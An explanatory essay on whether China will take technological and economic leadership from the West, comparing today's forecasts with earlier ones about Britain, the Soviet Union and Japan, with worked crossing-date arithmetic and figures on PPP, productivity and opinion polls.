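# Will China take technological leadership from the West? The forecasts, the 1980s fear of Japan, and the base rates

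## What it would mean for technological leadership to change hands

A country has technological leadership when it is ahead of all others in developing, making or using technology, or in the size of the economy that funds it. The United States has led in most of these respects since the Second World War. Since about 2010, many economists, banks and policy analysts have forecast that China will take the lead, and some have given a year.

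People discussing these forecasts bring up Japan because forecasters once said the same of it and were wrong. The futurist Herman Kahn predicted in 1970 that Japan's economy would pass America's around 2000, and in 1995 a Los Angeles Times article said this was only months away. David Fickling retells both stories in Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never* (2019) as a lesson about extrapolating trends. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China* draws the same lesson but also sets out how the two cases differ. Japan was already rich and was a treaty ally that relied on American protection, whereas China is a rival and the average Chinese person is still fairly poor. Analysts who expect China to stall also use the precedent. Rhodium Group's *China's Moment of Weakness*, for example, raises the possibility of a lost decade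 like Japan's 1990s. But one failed challenger is weak evidence, and the comparison is of little use without knowing exactly what Japan failed to win.

### Four kinds of leadership

A country can lead at the research frontier, where new knowledge and the first working versions of a technology appear. ASPI, an Australian strategic policy think tank, tracks 74 technologies by counting papers in the most-cited 10% of their field. From 2021 to 2025, China published more of these papers than any other country in 69 of the 74 technologies. ASPI treats the count as a measure of research effort and a sign of future strength, and warns against reading it as a country's current technological level.

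Leadership in production means making the goods in volume and at a price that sells. China makes three-quarters of the world's batteries, according to *Balancing a Bigger China* by Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the White House from 2021 to 2024.

Leadership can also mean economy-wide use, or how widely firms and households have adopted a technology. Countries can rank quite differently on this measure than on the other two. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%. Yet Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* says the US "leads the world in AI innovation". The share of people using AI is a crude measure because it leaves out what they do with it, but it is enough to show that the country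 that builds the best systems need not use them most widely.

The last item on the list is total economic size, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. It isn't a technology, but it pays for the laboratories, factories and subsidies behind the other items. A large economy doesn't guarantee a lead in any particular technology, and the Netherlands has a very important lead in chipmaking machines despite its small economy.

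Scholars disagree about which of these matters most for a country's rise. An older theory emphasises leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton, chemicals or memory chips. According to this theory, these industries bring national power, and the country that enters one first keeps the advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which raise productivity in most industries once widely adopted. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) summarises the book's argument that what counts is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users through the whole economy.

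In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding argues that most of the gain from a technology comes when ordinary firms adopt it, and that firms can adopt what foreigners invented. Ding cites an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for over 90 percent of productivity improvements in rich countries. Patents and research budgets are therefore a poor guide to growth, and they misled Western observers of the Soviet Union, which pioneered many technologies but spread few of them. Ding thinks China has the same weakness. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States.

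There are counterarguments, some of which Ding acknowledges. Invention and adoption usually go together, because the inventor has a head start, and high-speed rail and mobile payments spread very fast in China. The evidence on robots is harder to interpret. Ding lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt, whereas Doshi points out that China installs half of the world's industrial robots. They can both be right, because an adoption rate is divided by the number of firms or workers, which is very large in China, while a share of world installations isn't. Anyone who claims that China leads or trails in economy-wide use therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

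### Who counts as the West

"Western" leadership can mean the lead of the United States alone, or of the United States together with the allies that supply its chipmaking tools and advanced chips. Whether China takes that lead can depend on which definition is used.

Advanced chips show most clearly why it matters which countries count as the West. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026), and its customers include TSMC of Taiwan and Intel of the United States. The West has a monopoly on these machines only if it includes the Netherlands, because no American company makes them.

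Doshi makes the same comparison for whole economies. The partners in this calculation are the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand.

| Measure | China and the United States alone | China and the United States with partners |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | China 25 to 30% larger | Coalition more than twice China's size |
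| Manufacturing | China has twice the capacity | Coalition about half of world output, China about a third |
| Patents and top-cited papers | China ahead | Coalition well ahead |

The coalition column somewhat overstates the West's position. It includes India and Mexico, and few people would call India's economy Western. The partners also compete with each other rather than acting together, and Washington has put tariffs on several of them. Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* reports that Doshi, who wants to turn the coalition into a working system, conceded in a 2026 speech that its advantage is for now "entirely theoretical". The wider definition therefore fits best in industries such as chips, where the allies already work as a single supply chain, and fits badly where it only adds up national totals.

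The definition also matters for the Japanese precedent, because Japan was an American ally in the 1980s and is on Doshi's list today. If Japan had overtaken the United States, leadership would have stayed within the alliance, which would not be the case if China did so.

### Two ways to compare economies

The United States reports its GDP in dollars and China reports its GDP in yuan, so comparing them requires a conversion. This can be done at the market exchange rate, which is the price at which banks trade the currencies, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen, 2018) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York. The implied PPP rate is two dollars to the pound, whatever the market exchange rate is. The real calculation uses the prices of a wide range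 of goods and services.

The methods give similar results when both countries are rich, but not when one is poorer, because services such as haircuts and bus rides are cheap in the poorer country and can't be exported. The economist Scott Sumner uses the Beijing subway as an example in TheMoneyIllusion's *Some thoughts on PPP in China, the US, and Japan*. A ride there costs about 55 cents, a fifth of the New York fare. The same four billion rides a year come to about $2 billion at the market exchange rate and $10 billion at New York prices.

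Whether the United States or China has the larger economy depends on whether output is compared at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). *Europe, the US, and China* (Frankel, 2026) puts the United States 47% ahead at market exchange rates, but at PPP it has China passing the United States in 2017. That date is uncertain; the British consultancy Cebr (2023) puts it in 2013.

Krugman (2026) observes in *Geoeconomics, Part I* that neither measure is factually wrong, since they "measure different things". He prefers PPP for comparing the power of states, partly because market exchange rates fluctuate from year to year. Frankel, who favours market rates, rightly replies that PPP estimates can also change sharply when statisticians survey prices, which they do only every few years. The 2005 survey cut the estimate of China's PPP economy by 40%, and the next survey raised the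 2005 figure by about 20%. Frankel also argues that power abroad depends on what a currency buys abroad. A government that wants a naval base on a Pacific island, for example, has to pay in dollars or yuan at the market exchange rate.

The reply refutes the argument from stability but not Sumner's subway example, because Chinese prices are lower and converting at market rates understates the country's output. For technology, the choice between PPP and market rates should depend on what the money buys. A Chinese laboratory pays its engineers and builders at Chinese prices, so PPP comes closer to measuring what its budget can buy. When it imports a machine or a foreign chip, it pays the world price, so the market rate applies.

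### How to work out a crossing date

A crossing date is the year in which, on some forecast, the challenger (the country on the way up) passes the incumbent (the country in the lead). Growth rates alone do not determine it. Noah Smith shows in Noahpinion's *How do we measure whether China's economy is "ahead" of America's?* that China was falling further behind the United States at market exchange rates even on its official growth figure of 5% a year. What was missing is the currency. The full calculation is:

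years = ln(incumbent's GDP / challenger's GDP) / (challenger's growth − incumbent's growth + yearly real rise of the challenger's currency)

The formula divides the gap between the two economies by the speed at which the challenger closes it. Because growth compounds, the gap is measured as the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio between the economies, which shrinks by the same amount each year if growth rates are steady. A currency's "real" rise is its rise in the market plus the amount by which inflation at home exceeds inflation in the other country. Both make the challenger's output worth more in the incumbent's money. A comparison at PPP values both countries' output at the same prices, so it doesn't need the currency term.

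Take an invented case. The incumbent's GDP is $20 trillion and the challenger's is $10 trillion, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.693. The challenger grows by 5% a year, the incumbent by 2%, and the challenger's currency gains 1% a year in real terms. The speed is 0.05 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04, and 0.693 divided by 0.04 is about 17 years. Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

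| Challenger's growth | Real change in its currency | Years to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1% | 17 |
| 5% | none | 23 |
| 4% | none | 35 |
| 4% | −1% | 69 |
| 3% | −1% | never |

The same is true of a real forecast. At the end of 2011 The Economist estimated that China could pass the United States as early as 2018. The CFA Institute's *Will China's GDP Surpass That of the US in This Decade?* (2015) lists the assumptions: real growth of 7.75% a year in China and 2.5% in America, inflation of 4% and 1%, and a yuan that gained 3% a year against the dollar. China's economy was $5.9 trillion in 2010 and America's was $14.5 trillion, according to a report by GHN, a news site, on an earlier version of the magazine's calculation. With those numbers the formula gives 2018. But only 5.25 of the 11.25 percentage points by which China was assumed to gain on America each year came from faster growth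 in output. Inflation and the currency supplied the other six. Without them the crossing moves to 2027, even though the assumed growth in output is the same.

The formula also assumes that every rate stays constant, which is its main weakness over long periods. Much of a poor country's fast growth comes from adopting methods that richer countries already use, and this catch-up growth slows as fewer methods are left to adopt. More generally, unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the world average, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. A forecaster who puts a booming economy's growth over the last ten years into the formula will therefore usually get a date that is too early.

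### Precedents, and forecasts that can fail

One way to forecast whether China will take the lead is to ask how similar cases turned out. Those past cases are called a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If three countries had challenged the leading economy and one had passed it, the base rate would be one in three. A forecaster would start from that figure before considering anything particular to China.

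Deciding which past cases resemble China's is hard, and much of the argument about China is over that choice. Fickling compares China to Japan, which suggests that China will fail to take the lead. Doshi compares America to Britain, which lost its lead to larger industrial rivals, and argues that America today is closer to Britain in 1900 than to America in 1945. Both precedents resemble the present in some respects, and there are so few cases that adding or dropping one changes the base rate a great deal.

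We can compute a base rate only for forecasts that can be checked, which means they need a measure, a threshold and a date. ASPI's rating of the risk that a single country will monopolise a technology has a measure and a threshold. The risk is rated high where one country publishes more than three times as many top-cited papers as its nearest competitor and is home to at least eight of the ten leading institutions. China meets that test in 41 of the 74 technologies. But ASPI gives no date by which a monopoly on the technology itself should follow, so no outcome could prove the warning wrong. ASPI also cites another source's projection that China will overtake the United States in public research spending by 2028. That projection has a date, so anyone who knows which conversion rate the forecasters used will be able to check it.

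The choice between market exchange rates and PPP can decide a bet. Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, thought The Economist's 2018 date was too early and offered to bet the magazine that by the end of that year "China will not be the largest economy in the world". The wording, which Safehaven reprinted, has a threshold and a date but no measure. The magazine had used market exchange rates, and at those rates American GDP in 2018 was $20.54 trillion and China's was $13.09 trillion, so Pettis was right. He would have lost at PPP, because China was already the larger economy on the dates that Frankel and Cebr give.

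## Two earlier challenges: America passes Britain, and the Soviet Union fails to pass America

Before the fear of Japan, people had expected other countries to overtake the leader. Around 1900 British writers warned that Germany or America would take Britain's place, and from the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would overtake America. The forecasts rested on similar evidence in both cases, but America did pass Britain, while the Soviet economy never grew much beyond half the size of America's.

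### What Britons feared

In 1895 a London publisher sent the journalist Ernest Edwin Williams to find out why German exports were growing so fast. Williams wrote in *Made in Germany* (1896), which ran through six editions in its first year, that "the industrial glory of England is departing, and England does not know it." The publisher wanted a single cause, but Williams gave about a dozen. Germans worked longer hours for lower pay. Tariffs let German firms charge high prices at home and sell the surplus abroad, sometimes below cost. State-owned railways carried goods cheaply, consuls looked for orders, and technical schools trained the workforce. Williams also accused young Germans of taking jobs in English firms to steal manufacturing secrets. Most of these points also appear in recent complaints about Chinese industry.

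Harold Cox replied in December 1896 with *Are we ruined by the Germans?*, a defence of free trade written for the Cobden Club. He argued that British trade was still expanding and that Germany was one of Britain's best customers. His argument doesn't really answer Williams, because a country's trade can grow while its share of the world's trade shrinks.

The newspaper editor W. T. Stead (1902) thought America was the real challenger. In *The Americanisation of the World*, he wrote that Britain would lose its commercial and financial primacy, probably very soon, unless the Empire merged with the United States. Much of his argument rested on population. Over the nineteenth century the United Kingdom had grown from 15.7 million people to 41.5 million, and the United States from 5.3 million to 76.3 million. Stead also had to decide what counted as Britain, just as forecasters today have to decide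 what counts as the West. He counted only white people, which put America ahead of the whole British Empire by 66 million to 55 million, although the Empire's total population was far larger than America's.

These books were widely read and had some basis in fact. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* describes an "avalanche" of them and reports that British growth did slow. Output per head had grown by 2% a year for two decades, but it grew by little more than 1% a year from 1873 to 1899 and by 0.84% a year from then until 1914.

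### When America passed Britain

America overtook Britain at different times on different measures. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the American economy became larger than Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice its size by 1913. Paul Bairoch estimated that America's share of world manufacturing passed Britain's between 1880 and 1900. *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004) found that America drew level in output per worker around 1890 and pulled ahead over the next decade.

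| Measure | When America passed Britain | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker in manufacturing | Before 1840 | America at about twice the British level from 1840 onwards |
| Total output | Early 1870s | America more than twice Britain's size by 1913 |
| Share of world manufacturing | Between 1880 and 1900 | America from 14.7% to 23.6%, Britain from 22.9% to 18.5% |
| Output per worker, whole economy | About 1890 | America at 95% of the British level in 1870 |
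| Output per head | Between the 1870s and the early 1900s | Historians disagree |

The disagreement in the last row comes from the method. Historians compare the two countries' output and prices in one benchmark year, then use each country's growth rates to work out the levels in other years. A different benchmark gives a different date for when America passed Britain. Maddison's original figures put it in the early twentieth century. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita Maddison Project Database* (2025), Ward and Devereux used other benchmarks in 2003 to argue that America already led in the 1870s, and Broadberry disputed this. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, still put Britain ahead in 1870. Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, in *Changing Economic Leadership*, built a new benchmark for about 1910 and concluded that America passed Britain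 earlier than Maddison had thought. More than a century later, historians still disagree about the date by about thirty years. A forecast that gives a single year for a similar event is therefore more precise than the measurements allow.

An American factory worker already produced twice as much as a British one in 1840, as the top row of the table shows, but the whole American economy took another fifty years to catch up. Broadberry and Irwin explain the delay by the far larger number of Americans working on farms. In 1849 an American farm worker produced about $168 a year, against $286 for the average American worker, so the large farm population pulled the average down. Britain was also well ahead in services. America caught up as workers left the land and its services improved. Its lead in manufacturing hardly changed, and if anything was larger before 1860 than later. Broadberry (1998),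 in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, finds that Germany also caught up mainly by moving people out of farming and improving its services.

The usual explanation for why American factories were so productive is that plentiful land and raw materials made labour scarce, which gave manufacturers a reason to use machines. American firms used machinery to turn out standard goods, while British firms relied on skilled craftsmen who made goods to order. The economic historian Alexander Field raised the difficulty that American manufacturers did not use more capital per worker than British ones. His suggested answer is that most capital at the time was buildings, so Americans could have had more machines without more capital overall.

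### Did observers name the right challenger?

Williams had good reason to worry about Germany. *Made in Germany* has a chapter on chemicals, and by 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Germany also narrowly passed Britain in total manufacturing just before the First World War, with 14.8% of world output to Britain's 13.6% on Bairoch's estimates. But America's share by then was 32%. Williams was right that Britain would lose its lead in production, but he expected Germany to take it.

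The mistake is easy to understand. British shops sold German goods, which an 1887 act required to be stamped with their origin, and the two governments were quarrelling while Williams's work came out in instalments. America's advantage lay largely in a huge home market that few British buyers ever saw. Anyone who judged by the most advanced new industry would also have picked Germany. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) uses the case as evidence that diffusion matters more than leading sectors. He attributes America's rise to the wide reach of interchangeable manufacture and a large supply of mechanical engineers.

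By the turn of the century some observers did point to America. Frank Vanderlip, an American banker and former assistant secretary of the Treasury, began *The American "Commercial Invasion" of Europe* (1902) with a comparison in which England was still the richest country and Germany had the most energy in Europe but had "travelled too fast". Stead named America too, but his book came out about thirty years after America had passed Britain in total output, and about ten years after it had done so in output per worker. His claim about economic size therefore described something that had already happened. Only the part about finance was still a forecast, since London remained the world's main financial centre until the First World War.

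### Sputnik and the growth race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and the launch suggested that Soviet science and schools might be better than America's. Within a year, the Pentagon had set up the research agency now known as DARPA, and Congress had created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

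Sputnik was a real first at the research frontier, but the Soviet state had given the field some of its best engineers and a great deal of money, so the achievement was poor evidence about the rest of the economy. Growth figures, though, also seemed to show that the Soviet Union was catching up. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) describes how seriously Washington took them. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned in 1958 that Soviet growth was the most serious challenge America had ever faced in peacetime. The next year he told Congress that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9% a year, the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. In the first presidential debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44% of America's and said that he did not want to see it reach 60 or 70%.

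The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went further and predicted that Soviet production per head would pass America's by about 1970. The Communist Party wrote that goal into its programme in 1961, but it was unlikely to be met. The CIA later estimated that Soviet output in 1961 was 48% of America's. By the formula for crossing dates, the Soviet economy would have had to grow about eight percentage points a year faster than America's to match its total output within nine years. Matching output per head would have required even faster growth, because the Soviet Union had more people.

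Soviet growth slowed almost as soon as the programme appeared. In January 1964 the CIA reported that growth had fallen from between 6 and 10% in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests accounted for much of the drop, but the recovery was limited, and American growth had meanwhile doubled. In 1970 the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy had grown from 48% of the size of America's in 1961 to only 51% in 1969. At that pace it would have caught up around 2058. The CIA later estimated that the ratio peaked at about 58% in the mid-1970s and then fell to 55%.

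### The receding dates in Samuelson's textbook

University students got a more hopeful picture of the Soviet economy. The best-selling introduction to economics was by Paul Samuelson, who later won a Nobel prize. From 1961 it included a graph that projected Soviet and American output. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, used the graph in three editions to find the dates when Soviet output would overtake American output. The early date assumes the fastest Soviet growth that Samuelson thought plausible and the slowest American growth. The late date assumes the fastest growth for both. Tabarrok (2010), in *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, adds the dates from the 1980 edition.

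| Edition | Early crossing date | Late crossing date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

The projected crossing dates came closer in 1967 before they receded, although the evidence had got worse for the Soviet Union. Samuelson admitted beside the graph that America seemed to have grown at the top of its projected range since 1960 and the Soviet Union perhaps at the bottom, which he blamed on bad weather and a shorter working week. Neither date allows for that combination, because both assume the fastest Soviet growth. A reader who looked only at the two dates would have thought they covered the whole range of likely outcomes.

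Other textbooks made a similar mistake. In the 1963 edition of his textbook, Campbell McConnell put the Soviet economy at half the size of America's and growing two to three times as fast. Ten editions later, in 1990, he still put it at half the size. Those statements can't both be right, because an economy that starts at half the size of another and grows two percentage points a year faster will reach 86% of its size after 27 years. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found textbooks that reported both faster Soviet growth and an unchanging ratio over two decades.

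Economists have argued about why the textbook authors didn't notice. Levy and Peart blame the simplicity of the model. Samuelson and McConnell treated the two economies as equally efficient and differing only in how much they invested. Soviet planners invested more, so in the model the Soviet economy had to grow faster. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left, described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the error, which suggests that sympathy for socialism was not the cause. Caplan, in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, still thinks it was, and points out that the comparison left out economists who were firmly on the right. That is a fair criticism of such a small sample, but it doesn't explain why Tarshis and Heilbroner did better than Samuelson.

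The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecasters, arguing that they knew central planning was inefficient and were making reasonable use of standard growth theory. Caplan disputes this in *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong's argument is a good defence of the 1961 edition, when Soviet growth was fast by anyone's measure, but a weak one of the 1980 edition, because specialists had known for more than a decade that growth was slowing. The Harvard economist Abram Bergson called the slowdown a "very familiar fact" in 1966, and it had been in newspaper headlines since 1964. Samuelson's 1989 edition still said that a command economy "can function and even thrive".

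### Why Soviet growth figures misled

Soviet statistics were unreliable, and the people who compiled them had strong reasons to exaggerate. The party justified present hardship by promising that growth would bring abundance. In factories, managers shared the rewards for meeting the plan with the accountants and party officials meant to check on them. The historian Robert Conquest, whom Levy and Peart quote, recalled that the government suppressed the 1937 census and had the officials responsible shot for "diminishing the population".

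Western analysts knew about these problems and made their own estimates. After the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of estimating the Soviet economy at three times its true size. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's estimates were probably too high, but not by nearly that much, because an economy that small could not have supported the Soviet armed forces. Some of the sharpest critics of the estimates calculated their own growth rates and got similar results. Bad statistics are therefore only part of the explanation. Even the CIA's figures, which may have made the Soviet economy look better than it was, showed from the 1960s that the Soviet Union was hardly catching up.

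A bigger problem was where the growth came from. Economists divide growth into three parts:

growth of output = growth of productivity + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour

Here capital means machines and buildings, and a is the weight of capital in production, often about a third. Productivity is whatever growth remains after counting the extra capital and labour, and it includes better technology and better organisation. The Soviet Union had grown largely by adding capital and labour, and Bergson explained in the 1960s why this could not go on. The workforce was growing more slowly than output, so capital had to grow faster than output to make up the difference. That requires a country to invest a larger share of its income every year, which leaves less for everything else. Once the share stops rising, capital eventually grows only as fast as output, and the equation becomes:

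growth of output = growth of labour + growth of productivity / (1 − a)

If labour grows by 1.5% a year and a is 0.4, the economy can keep growing by about 6.2% a year when productivity grows by 2.8%, but by only 2.5% when productivity grows by 0.6%. The CIA estimated that Soviet productivity grew at the higher rate in the late 1950s and the lower rate in the early 1960s. It published these estimates in 1967, so anyone forecasting after that could have worked out that the fast growth would not last. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer later estimated that productivity growth fell to 0.1% a year in the 1970s and was negative in the 1980s.

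Economists at the time considered other possible causes of the slowdown. The CIA at first blamed military spending, which a government could have cut, but its analysts had dropped the idea by 1970. Defence had fallen from about 15% of output during the Korean War to 9% by 1960, so the economy had grown fastest when the military burden was heaviest.

### Copying IBM

Productivity stopped growing partly because Soviet industry was bad at putting new technology to use. By the 1960s it had already imported the simpler foreign methods, and the more advanced ones were harder to adopt. Joseph Berliner, who studied Soviet factories, observed in 1973 that technical knowledge travels most effectively through people, then through products, and least effectively through publications. The Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people.

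Computers are one example. Soviet engineers had built capable machines of their own since the early 1950s, but the models could not run each other's programs, and software was scarce. In the late 1960s the government decided to build a single family of computers for the whole Eastern bloc, known as the Unified System. It would be compatible with IBM's System/360, so that Soviet users could run IBM's large stock of software instead of writing their own. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the fastest Soviet computer of the time, opposed the plan.

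IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor. Copying gave the Eastern bloc a common standard and a great deal of software, which the separate Soviet designs had never provided. But engineers who had to wait for an American machine before copying it were bound to stay years behind, and they had neither IBM's support staff nor the American firms that kept finding new uses for computers. The lag grew as Western users moved on to smaller and then personal computers, which Soviet industry made late and in small numbers. Although the Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit, it never came close to America in the civilian use of computers.

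### What the two cases had in common

The American challenge to Britain and the Soviet challenge to America looked much alike when people made these forecasts. Each challenger had more people than the incumbent, had been growing faster for years, and still had many farm workers who could move to more productive jobs. The incumbent's growth had slowed. Britain's fell by about half after 1873, and America's was only 2.8% a year in Eisenhower's second term. In both cases, people who raised the alarm also had political goals. Williams wanted Britain to change its trade policy, Stead wanted it to form a union with America, and Kennedy wanted to win the presidency.

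A forecaster using only growth rates would therefore have expected both challengers to succeed. Output per worker would have been a better guide. In 1870 the average American worker already produced about 95% as much as the average British worker, so America needed little more than a growing population to become the larger economy. In 1961 the Soviet Union had more people than America but produced less than half as much, so to catch up it had to more than double its output per person.

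## Japan's economy: forecasts that it would become number one, and the outcome

Japan was a more serious challenger than the Soviet Union had been. Its output per person was already 55% of America's in 1973 and rising fast, according to *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994). America's economy had become larger than Britain's without producing more per worker, but Japan had only half as many people as the United States, so it would have had to produce about twice as much per person to overtake it. Even so, forecasts that Japan would have the world's largest economy kept appearing from 1970 to 1995.

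### The forecasts

Only some of the well-known writers on Japan predicted that it would pass America. Others warned that America was falling behind, or urged Americans to learn from Japanese methods.

| Year | Who | Claim | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Herman Kahn, futurist | Japan might have the world's largest economy | Late 20th or early 21st century |
| 1970 | Maurice Stans, US commerce secretary | Japan "could very well" take first place | Within 20 years |
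| 1979 | Ezra Vogel, Harvard sociologist | Japan did many things better, and Americans should learn from it | None |
| 1987 | Paul Kennedy, Yale historian | Japan would probably grow faster than the other major powers | None |
| 1988 | Clyde Prestowitz, former trade negotiator | Japan already led in industry, technology and finance | Already past |
| 1995 | Eamonn Fingleton, journalist in Tokyo | Japan would overtake America | By 2000 |

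Kahn was more cautious than later accounts of his forecast suggest. NZPA-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*, a news report from the day his book came out, quotes him as writing that Japanese growth "might well result" in the world's largest national product. Time's *Toward the Japanese Century*, published early in 1970, put Japan's output at $200 billion and America's at $932 billion. By the formula for crossing dates, Japan had to gain on America by about 5% a year to draw level in thirty years, and by nearly 8% a year to do it in the twenty that Stans allowed. Kahn expected Japan to grow by 9% a year until 2000, according to Aliber's *Japan — The First Superstate?* (2002). If America grew by 4% a year, Japan would draw level in about 2001.

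Japan had grown by about 10% a year for most of the 1950s and 1960s, so 9% didn't look absurd. The mistake was to assume another thirty years of it. Krugman shows that if the growth rates of 1963 to 1973 had continued, Japan would have passed America in output per person in 1985 and in total output in 1998. Between those dates Japan would have gone from matching American incomes to almost doubling them, with no richer country left to copy. In fact Japanese growth fell to 3.7% a year between 1973 and 1992. Extending the growth rates of those years delays the crossing in total output to 2047.

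Growth had therefore slowed well before the books of the 1980s appeared. Krugman complained that most writers on Japan's rise ignored the slowdown and wrote as if Japan still had the economy of the 1960s.

Vogel's *Japan as Number One* is often listed among the failed forecasts, mostly because of its title. Vogel wrote in RealClearWorld (2012) that he chose the title to shock Americans and "did not argue that Japan would be the world's largest economy". The book praised Japanese schools, low crime, manufacturing quality and civil servants. It became a bestseller in Japan, where leaders had been unsure whether their system had helped or hindered growth, and Taipei Times (2024) calls it a "seal of approval" for them. But Vogel and Prestowitz were later among 33 supporters of industrial policy who made a narrower forecast, that Japan would pass America in the output of computers and related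 products before the end of the 1990s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's mid-1990s article *So Who Said Japan Would Rule World Computer Industry?*

Kennedy's bestseller on the rise and fall of great powers gave no date either. Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* lists his reasons for expecting Japan to grow quickly, including an "immensely strong" industrial base and a hard-working labour force. His growth forecast can still be checked, and it was wrong. From 1992 to 1997 Japan grew by about 1% a year, while the world economy grew by nearly 3%.

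Prestowitz went further than any of them, arguing in *Trading Places* that by 1987 America led only in military power. This was a claim about the present, and he gave no way to test it, but his examples held up poorly. In 1988 he said America had abandoned high-definition television to Japan. The Japanese system used analogue signals, and American firms overtook it with a more advanced one. He later admitted "mea culpa, and I have a lot of company", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that collected such claims in 1998.

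The last forecasts came in 1995, when Japan had already stagnated for four years. The subtitle of Fingleton's *Blindside* gave a date for Japan to overtake the United States, and Business Week named it one of the ten best business books of the year. That year, a Los Angeles Times article also put Japan only months from matching American GDP. Both forecasts depended on a very strong yen.

### What Americans thought

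Most Americans believed that Japan was already ahead. Gallup interviewed 2,048 of them in person early in 1989 for Times Mirror's *The People, the Press & Politics* (1989). It also questioned about 150 American business, financial and government leaders, and small groups of foreign investors.

| Leading economic power | US public | US leaders | Japanese investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, in 1989 | 58% | 21% | 4% |
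| United States, in 1989 | 29% | 72% | 96% |
| Japan, in 2000 | 45% | 18% | 8% |
| United States, in 2000 | 33% | 64% | 76% |

Japan's economy was at most three-fifths the size of America's at the time, so the public was wrong about both the present and the future. The leaders were mostly right about both. Only 25 Japanese investors took part, but their answers were so one-sided that the small sample hardly matters. British investors were split, with 46% naming Japan as the leading power and 42% naming the United States.

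People may have been judging by the Japanese cars and video recorders that Americans were buying, and by the American companies and property that Japanese firms had started to buy. American opinion of Japan worsened over the next two years. Late in 1989 a Japanese company bought control of Rockefeller Center in New York, which it later sold at a loss. The share of Americans with a favourable view of Japan fell from 87% in 1985 to 62% in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On Japan and the Japanese*. In November 1991, when the Japanese stock market had been falling for almost two years, 77% told Gallup that Japan was an economic threat. When Gallup repeated the question in 2016, the figure was 24%.

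By May 2000, 65% of Americans named the United States as the leading economic power. But in February 2008, 40% named China and only 33% the United States (Gallup, 2008), although China's economy was still smaller, even at purchasing power parity. Polls like these are good evidence of anxiety but a poor guide to which economy is larger.

### The sceptics and their reasons

Bill Emmott, a former Tokyo correspondent for The Economist, published *The Sun Also Sets* in 1989, at the height of the boom. According to a 1989 review in Publishers Weekly, he argued that Japan's financial power came from high savings and from exporting more than it imported, and that this surplus had paid for factories abroad but had also driven up land and share prices, perhaps to a dangerous level. Emmott thought the surplus had peaked and would disappear within ten years, because the Japanese were becoming consumers,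 importers and speculators.

Emmott was right about Japan's prospects and about asset prices, but wrong about the surplus. According to Fingleton, Japan's current account surpluses, which count trade and income from abroad, were 2.1 times as large in the 1990s as in the 1980s. A country's surplus equals what it saves minus what it invests at home. Emmott expected saving to fall, but investment fell instead after the crash, and Japan kept its surplus.

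Fingleton made almost the opposite mistake. In September 1987, two years before the crash, he had warned in Euromoney that Japanese banks were shaky. He also correctly predicted that exporters would keep gaining strength. But he thought the rest of the economy was well protected from the banks' troubles and treated exports as the part that mattered. Exports are a small part of a large economy's output, so strong exporters could not make up for weak spending at home.

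Krugman's doubts held up best, because he looked at where growth came from. He accepted that Japan differed from the Soviet Union because its rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s came from using capital and labour more efficiently as well as from adding more of them. But most of the catching up was over, and he thought output per person might never reach the American level. Japan's output per person was 83% of that level in 1992 and had fallen to about 72% by 2008. Even Krugman was too hopeful about the near future, expecting the recession to end soon and a vigorous recovery to follow.

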